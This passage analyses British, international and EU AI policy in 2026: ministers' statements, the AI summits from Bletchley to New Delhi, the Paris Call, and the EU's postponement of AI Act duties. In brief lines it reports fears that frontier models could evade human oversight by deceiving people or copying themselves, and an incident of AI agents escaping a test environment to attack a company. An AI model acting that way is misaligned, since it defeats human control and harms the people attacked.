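In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more emphasis on expertise. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills and factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. He compared this with the need for expert institutions today and praised AISI's hundred or so specialists.

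The history of factory inspection is at least as good an argument for a law. The Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectors and gave them the right to enter the mills. AISI has far more staff than the first inspectorate, but it still needs AI companies' permission to examine their models.

Narayan's language was strong. He spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", and Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reported his description of frontier AI as a question of national security and of "democratic power". The decisions he announced that day were more modest. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, his written statement to MPs, ministers would:

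- extend a programme that had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 software vulnerabilities across 18 government departments;
- plan how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm;
- explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders to verify developers' claims about their systems;
- consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control, for instance through reports of near misses.

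An AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, reporting directly to the prime minister, would lead the wider work. Narayan also said that talks with the companies and the American government had preserved AISI's early access to models, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The title of the Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was accurate, since most of the package would protect potential victims of dangerous AI without placing any duty on its developers. These defences are worth building whatever the law says, because Britain also has to cope with models from companies that ignore its wishes. But even good defences don't replace finding out before release what a model can do.

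The next day Byrne's committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of four leading developers. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said companies could not have the "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

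### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. Attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier, apparently with the help of AI tools. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also quoted AISI's letter on loss of control, credited Sunak with founding the institute, and proposed four principles:

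1. People keep control of AI at every level, and can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medical research, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

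Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on these guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. Its brief was both to pursue AI's opportunities and to manage the technology safely.

The second and third principles could be clauses of a frontier AI law. Earlier that month, Byrne's committee had named mandatory incident reporting and independent verification among the gaps in British law. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records Byrne welcoming the principles and asking whether the companies would follow them. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. For the time being, though, he was only asking companies to be transparent.

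Agreement at the G20 will be difficult. The group works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Burnham had presented Britain to the United Nations as a possible honest broker, but Ahmed wrote that the White House had reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. Burnham called his principles a start towards "global guardrails". He credited the word "guardrails" to Donald Trump, perhaps to make the principles easier for Washington to accept.

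The summit in Manchester is not until November 2027. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) quoted Burnham's warning that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm. Two days after Burnham gave evidence, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks.

### Reynolds and the access argument

On the BBC on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds made the government's clearest case against a law requiring independent testing of AI models before release. He said such a law might lead to Britain losing access to frontier models, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for such testing to become the norm. Reynolds argued that a law was "not something any one country could pass", since much of the race was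 between the United States and China. He said that making rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

British companies, hospitals and universities have access to frontier models as customers, while AISI has access to test them before anyone else can use them. Constantin, citing The Guardian, reported that officials feared AISI would lose its access. This seems a more realistic fear than losing customer access, because a company loses revenue if it withdraws a model from sale but loses relatively little if it withholds one from British testers. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from them.

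That episode also weakens Reynolds's argument. Britain had no frontier law at the time, so avoiding legislation had not protected AISI's access. Ministers regained that access through negotiation, and a law could have made the talks harder or easier.

His point about single countries is partly right. A British law could not stop an American or Chinese company from building a dangerous model, and a cyberattack launched with that model could still reach Britain. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. But few supporters of compulsory testing expect a law to remove the risks. They want the state to know what a model can do before people in Britain start using it. Parliament can set conditions on products sold in Britain wherever the manufacturer is based, as it does for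 cars and medicines. It could also regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

### The replies

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He also favoured a regime shared with other middle powers, countries that are rich enough to matter as customers but do not lead in building frontier models. This would address the weakest part of his case, the small size of the British market. A company might leave Britain to avoid one awkward rule, but it would be much less willing to leave several large economies at once. But a shared regime would take time to negotiate, and Canada and Australia, two obvious partners, had dropped their own plans for mandatory rules.

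Onwurah's proposals concerned sales and liability. A rule on sales could require evidence of independent testing without requiring AISI to do it, so a company might comply by using tests from the American government's own centre. This would reduce the risk of a dispute with Washington, though Britain would have to trust somebody else's results. Liability would make a developer pay for harm its model caused, without requiring it to hand over an unreleased model. It works best for harms of moderate size, because courts act only after the damage is done and a company cannot compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

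OpenAI has supported binding rules on the largest developers. This weakens the access argument, because a company that wants rules is less likely to leave a country for adopting them. But a company can support binding rules in general and still object to a particular British version, especially if every country sets different tests. OpenAI also cannot speak for the White House, which seems to have been at least partly responsible for the autumn's interruption.

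Reynolds's argument and Burnham's plan are compatible if Britain intends to legislate after an international agreement. Signatories to a Manchester Compact would probably need national laws to make companies admit independent experts. Parliament often passes acts that come into force only when ministers decide, so the government could prepare a testing law now and bring it into force once other countries agreed to do the same. Reynolds's objection to acting alone would not apply to such a law, but ministers had not proposed one.

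### Words, institutions and law by December

Safety language had fully recovered by December, at least in the prime minister's statements. Sunak had said loss of control was possible in the most unlikely and extreme cases, whereas Burnham told MPs that the decisive choices would come during Britain's G20 presidency. Ministers still opened many statements with AI's benefits, but Sunak had done the same.

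The institutions responsible for AI were closer to the prime minister than before. AI now had a minister in cabinet, a taskforce and a cabinet committee, and AISI had regained its early access to models. All of this depended on Burnham's continued interest, and a later prime minister could abolish the new bodies as quickly as Burnham had abolished the science department.

The government had moved further from Labour's promise to legislate. Twycross (2025), a minister in Starmer's government, wrote to a Conservative peer in July 2025 that ministers were "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", provided it fitted a broader global approach. In December 2026 Reynolds argued that a legal duty to test could do more harm than good. Burnham's ministers were now arguing against the law that Starmer's had postponed, although they described the danger as greater than Starmer's had.

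The October clause in the cyber-security bill is a partial exception, since it could let ministers inspect AI companies and test their systems. It is also hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said. Ministers were asking Parliament for an inspection power, and a company that would leave Britain over a duty to submit its models might well object to that too.

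## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

By December 2026, British ministers were arguing that binding rules for frontier AI had to come from an international agreement. Governments had already held four AI summits since 2023, each ending with a declaration that created no legal duty. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but severe risks went from the main subject to a small part of a much wider agenda.

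### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's government called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised that people might fail to control a model whose aims did not match their own. The United States and China both signed, as did India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

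Their promises were much milder than their warnings. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to their own countries, support a research network and meet again in 2024, but they set no limits on what companies could build.

The declaration also has a good deal about AI's opportunities, bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries, and it recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. A later summit that praised growth or development was therefore still consistent with Bletchley unless it dropped the severe risks.

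The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, led the work and published an early version before the next summit.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, mostly online, with a broader agenda than Bletchley's. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that governments would discuss both safety and how to spur innovation. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces.

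Governments nevertheless described the severe risks more precisely than before. They recognised that a frontier model might be able to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). They agreed to work with companies on safeguards, and Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions. Seoul is good evidence that a summit could add innovation to its agenda without dropping safety.

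Companies made the firmest promises. Sixteen of them, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, each also agreed to define thresholds above which a risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the thresholds were due at the next summit, in France.

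This was a stronger promise than any government made at the four summits, because it specified when a company would have to stop. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce them. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* (2024).

There was already reason to worry about voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute the promised access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

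### Paris, February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron hosted France's meeting, the AI Action Summit, with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. The hosts of the second meeting, held the year before, had already dropped the word "safety" from the title and called it the AI Seoul Summit. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), Macron wanted to promote an optimistic view of AI, and the main themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for everyone.

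The French organisers also hoped to attract investment and make Europe a credible competitor to the United States and China, according to *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News. Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity to data centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with €200 billion for Europe, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Because Macron's figure was private money, it reveals little about his government's own spending priorities, but it does show what he wanted the summit to be remembered for.

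About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Published counts differ slightly, partly because the French left it open to late signatures. One of its priorities, reprinted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, is AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Others concern innovation, jobs, the environment and international governance. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praise the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments, and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information.

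Nothing in that paragraph resembles Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides, the New Zealand academic Knott pointed out that the statement did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team had just finished. Knott also quotes the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, who complained that the statement "completely ignores" the consensus on smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley.

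According to RUSI, organisers also relegated discussion of the report to a back room at the venue, and speakers from the opening address onwards told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. RUSI wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". RUSI works on security and might be expected to notice its absence, but the published statement fits this description fairly well.

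The Seoul commitments partly survived. More companies had joined by 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened, and some had frameworks to present. They presented them in hotels around the city, at events that participating organisations had hurriedly arranged. The summit should have allowed governments and the public to compare the companies' thresholds. Governments only "noted" the commitments and did not agree on common thresholds or say who would check that companies kept to their own.

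### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, went further than Macron. He told the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, he warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and wanted governments to put pro-growth policies ahead of safety.

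Vance and Macron both saw opportunity in AI but disagreed about rules. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said at the same summit, though the EU was about to start loosening its own. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* reported that Vance also warned other countries against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes". China signed the statement, so his objections to the summit were about geopolitics as well as regulation.

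France had chosen the summit's themes, and negotiators had finished the statement, before Vance spoke, so he was not to blame for the summit's neglect of safety. His speech had more effect afterwards, because other governments now knew that Washington might treat safety rules as hostile to American companies.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons, though many reports treated the refusals as a single event. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the American government wanted to put its own interests first, while the British government found the text too vague.

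Downing Street said the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). It wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and an answer to "harder questions" about national security. Two weeks later, Patrick Vallance repeated both objections in a written answer and added that Britain had agreed with much of the text.

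If that explanation is right, Britain refused because the statement was too weak. Knott's slides list the British government with Tegmark among the critics who favoured regulation. Three days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute and presented security as the government's main concern, which also fits this explanation.

The Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI, and its drafters noted that earlier summits had set the same limit. Britain had accepted it twice, at Bletchley and Seoul. But governments in Paris hardly discussed how someone might misuse a civilian model to attack computers or make a biological weapon, although they had discussed this at both earlier summits.

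There are also reasons to be sceptical. Downing Street mentioned "opportunity" as well as security. A government spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national interest", a standard that could justify almost any refusal (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, *US Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*). In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with the details and then praised the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025).

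The timing made people suspect that Keir Starmer was following Donald Trump, which Downing Street denied. A year later Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, which was at least as broad as the Paris one. This makes the suspicion a little more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the two governments could have disliked the Paris text for different reasons. The New Delhi principles were explicitly voluntary, which may have dealt with Britain's worry about global governance, but it is harder to see how they would have addressed its questions about national security.

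*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that the refusal damaged Britain's standing on safe AI. Starmer had not attended the summit to explain the decision. But the refusal is very weak evidence that Labour was retreating from safety, because the statement contained so little about severe risks that a government could reject it without weakening safety. Labour's failure to publish its frontier AI bill is much better evidence.

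### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit, the five-day AI Impact Summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) noted that it was the first in the series held in the Global South, and the headline also credited the summit with a $200 billion boost in investment.

Modi's government wanted to talk about what AI could do for development. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), earlier summits had emphasised frontier risks, safety guardrails and voluntary commitments, and India "widened the lens" to economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. (This is generous to Paris, which had already done most of the widening.)

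The New Delhi declaration had 88 signatories at first, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), published on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, later counted 91 countries and international organisations. The declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", which include secure and trusted systems, wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills development (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes all of the principles as voluntary.

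*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the summit's "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The article described the summit reasonably well, but "theoretical" was a poor description of the hazards. Within five months, AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked a real company.

### Was the wider agenda worth it?

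The organisers of the Paris and New Delhi summits had a serious case. A safety summit mostly interests countries that build frontier models or expect to influence the builders. Most countries do neither, and their governments reasonably ask whether AI will benefit their citizens at all. The UN secretary-general warned that most developing nations were being left "out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead, and that the world could divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots". If the countries left behind stay away from the summits, they will have little reason to follow any rules the others agree on.

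The French and Indian organisers also did some work on governance. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group met for seven months to look for points of consensus on matters including safety frameworks.

Another part of the defence is that present harms count too. AI is already affecting jobs, electricity use and the reliability of information, and the Paris statement addressed all of these. In Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*, the International Energy Agency announced an observatory to track AI's electricity use, a more definite result than most summit declarations achieve. But RUSI found that discussion of current harms in Paris was also "notably muted". If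 so, the summit mostly set aside both present and distant dangers in favour of investment.

The wider agenda brought in more countries, but Bletchley is evidence against the claim that safety had to give way to make this possible. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and promised help for developing countries. The organisers of later summits could have kept both the warning and the promise. They might have lost some signatures, most obviously the Trump administration's, but it did not sign in Paris anyway.

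The critics thought they had lost a regular meeting where American and Chinese officials discussed severe risks and companies had to account for their promises. Technical cooperation continued through a network of national institutes, which later dropped "safety" from its name. But technical staff can't make commitments for their governments, as leaders at a summit can at least promise to do. In June 2026 a Labour minister told the Lords that the summits were still one of the ways Britain worked with partners on secure and responsible AI, according to Westminster Brief.

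### Whether the host's party mattered

The hosts had different politics. Sunak was a Conservative, South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol also led a conservative government, Macron is a centrist, and Modi is a Hindu nationalist. Being on the right does not seem to explain how much attention a host gave to safety. Sunak and Yoon gave it the most, but Modi is also on the right, and his summit was mainly about development.

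The signatures also cut across party lines. On 6 February 2025, the governments of all EU member states voted to endorse the Paris statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). They included Pedro Sánchez's Socialists in Spain, Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition in Italy and Viktor Orbán's nationalists in Hungary. Modi's government signed the Bletchley declaration before it hosted the New Delhi summit.

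Macron's record is the clearest evidence against explaining governments' positions on AI by party. Under the same party, his government signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, then hosted the Paris summit that sidelined severe risks. In November 2026 he brought leaders together again to discuss those risks.

The United States is the exception, because a change of party probably does explain its reversal in Paris. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Trump's refused in Paris three weeks after taking office, although it went on to sign in New Delhi. Each host seems to have promoted what its country had to offer or needed: Britain had its new testing institute, France had nuclear power and wanted investors, and India had a huge population that could benefit from cheap AI. This explanation fits the summits better than party does, though four summits are too few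 to establish it.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a smaller meeting at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The meeting was separate from the summits but returned to their original subject. Macron said AI posed "real risks to our collective security", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

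It is unclear exactly who signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, because official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and states that the list was still open. The next day the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI.

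The Dutch list is probably the more recent one. Its text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both refer to "verification", but the Canadian version does not. Yet Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported on 11 November that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes what Andy Burnham said on the call and does not mention a signature. Britain may well have joined late, but if it did, Burnham's office did not announce it.

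The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The United States and China had both signed at Bletchley, and Google had signed the company commitments in Seoul.

The Paris Call is much more direct about severe risks than the Paris statement of 2025. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Its promises are also more detailed than Bletchley's:

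- Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose known risks and build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks.
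- Companies and governments will share warnings about serious incidents.

None of these promises has a deadline. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with "existing practices", so a company that already chooses its own evaluators can keep doing so. The French safety group CeSIA said the document lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. It is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments, which it cites as groundwork. In Seoul, companies promised to set their own limits and stop if they could not stay within them.

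The signatories did promise "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. How much this required depended on the country. The EU had binding rules for frontier models, though it was revising parts of its AI law. Britain had no such standards for developers.

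## The European Union's simplification of its AI rules

The EU passed a binding AI law just before it began to prioritize growth, so unlike Britain it had legal requirements it could weaken. In July 2026 it postponed the largest group of these requirements, which cover risky uses of AI such as sorting job applicants, until December 2027 or later. It left the requirements for frontier developers almost unchanged, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule.

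### How the AI Act works

The AI Act mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and makes companies tell people certain things, such as when they are talking to a chatbot. Its strictest requirements apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. The second is AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, mainly where it serves as a safety component.

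A company that sells a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, keep logs and make sure people can oversee it. The company must also assess the system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, however people use them. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. Developers of models that pose such risks must also notify the Commission, test the models (partly by trying to make them misbehave), reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

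The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi delivered a report on European competitiveness to Ursula von der Leyen. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology and called for at least €750 billion a year in extra investment. He commended the Act's ambitions but worried about its complexity and its overlap with data protection law. He also criticised the extra duties on the largest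 general-purpose models. A year later he wanted the EU to pause the Act's high-risk rules.

The Commission dropped a proposed AI law before it loosened an existing one. In 2022 it had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue when AI harmed them. Applicants rejected by an algorithm can rarely find out why, so the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful result. On 11 February 2025, the day of JD Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who led Parliament's work on the directive, objected.

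The Commission must have prepared its announcement before Vance spoke, and the proposal had made little progress for more than two years, so the date is weak evidence of a connection with him. The EU had also revised its general law on defective products to cover software, with effect from 9 December 2026. That law covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not discrimination, so it would not help the rejected applicant.

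In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which resembled Matt Clifford's plan for Britain. The Commission wanted to build up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and to at least triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. Part of the money came from the €200 billion that von der Leyen had announced in Paris. To simplify the rules, the Commission promised a help desk that would help companies comply with the AI Act, and seven months later it set out to change the law.

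### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed two digital omnibuses, which are single laws that amend several others. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) covered the AI Act. Under this proposal, duties for high-risk AI systems would begin only after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates and chose the Commission's final deadlines.

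| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards were ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards were ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
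| Ban on "nudification" systems and AI-made child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on those models | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

Parliament had wanted an even earlier date for marking content, 2 November 2026, according to the European Outdoor Group (2026), a trade association that followed the negotiations. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the law entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The first high-risk duties would otherwise have begun within a week.

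The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made several other changes:

- **Staff training.** The Act had obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission wanted governments merely to encourage this. In March the European Parliament voted to keep a duty on companies, and they must now take measures to support staff knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level.
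- **Registration.** Some companies build AI for a listed use but conclude that their own system is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to stop making them enter these systems in an EU database. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form.
- **Safety components.** The new definition is narrower. AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as high-risk, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, provided that a failure would not endanger anyone.
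- **Machinery.** AI in machines moves out of most of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements there by August 2028. It may also switch off requirements for other products where existing law protects people equally well.
- **Bias.** More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.
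- **Company size.** Some concessions for small firms now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business.

Legislators added the ban on nudification to the Commission's proposal after a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. Nudification means creating realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A developer whose system could foreseeably produce such images must now have adequate safeguards before selling it in the EU. The ban made the Act stricter in one respect, but it had little to do with the risks discussed at Bletchley.

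By early December 2026, the Act's bans, transparency rules and duties on general-purpose models applied. The new bans took effect on 2 December, which was also the deadline for marking content, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The duties on high-risk systems would not apply for another year.

### Was the delay justified?

The Commission's best argument was that companies did not yet know how to comply. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but leaves the definition to technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies. In the final law, legislators wrote that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also stressed the difficulties of small firms, which make up most European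 companies and are less able to afford lawyers to interpret unclear rules.

This is a reasonable case for some delay. A company that guessed wrongly about a requirement might have had to redesign its product a year later, and customers would have gained little from the first design. But the argument about small firms doesn't apply to the largest companies, which got the same extra time. Legislators could have postponed the duties only for small businesses, or begun with the requirements that need no technical standard, such as record-keeping.

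In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups attacked the Commission's two digital omnibus proposals as a historic rollback of digital rights. Part of their complaint was about the omnibus on personal data. On AI, they feared that people would go without protection from systems already making decisions about jobs, benefits and policing.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The omnibus confirmed that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model if the company lawfully sold at least one before the duties began. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the new requirements. Frequent software changes will bring some of these systems back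 under the rules, but companies will have a reason to keep their changes small.

Ground News' *European Parliament Delays Implementation of Parts of the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that after Parliament's first vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection bodies, warned of a regulatory vacuum and a patchwork of rules if high-risk products left the AI Act. Its members earn money from product inspections, so they had a financial interest in the outcome. The final law partly met the objection, because it moved only machinery out and set a deadline for equivalent rules.

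The Commission's claim that protection would not fall is only partly right. The written requirements for most high-risk systems are nearly as strict as they were in 2024, but they will take effect later than planned and cover fewer systems.

### Who voted for it

Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. On 26 March 2026, it backed its own version of the omnibus by a larger margin, 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. It approved the final deal on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

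The March figures below come from a count of the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), and the June figures from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Each cell lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Political group | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP; Christian democrats, centre-right) | 167–0–0 | 167–0–1 |
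| Socialists and Democrats (social democrats) | 101–2–3 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 57–0–12 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 38–7–3 | 35–2–9 |
| The Left | 9–25–3 | 8–31–2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 74–0–0 | 13–0–62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 83–0–0 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 25–0–2 | 0–0–22 |
| Members without a group | 15–11–0 | 9–14–5 |

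In March, the Left was the only group whose members mostly opposed the omnibus. In June, the centrist groups (the EPP, the Socialists and the liberals) cast 338 of the 423 votes in favour. The Greens cast another 35, and the conservatives and the far right cast only 33.

The EPP, the party responsible for much of the EU's turn to deregulation, preferred to change the AI Act with the centre-left, although in March it would also have had a majority with the groups to its right. It had passed cuts to corporate sustainability rules with those groups in November 2025, by 382 votes to 249, as Brussels Signal reported in *EPP joins new right-wing majority in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025). But when the right tried to amend the article setting the AI Act's start dates on the day of the March vote, it lost by 438 votes to 189, with one vote from the EPP.

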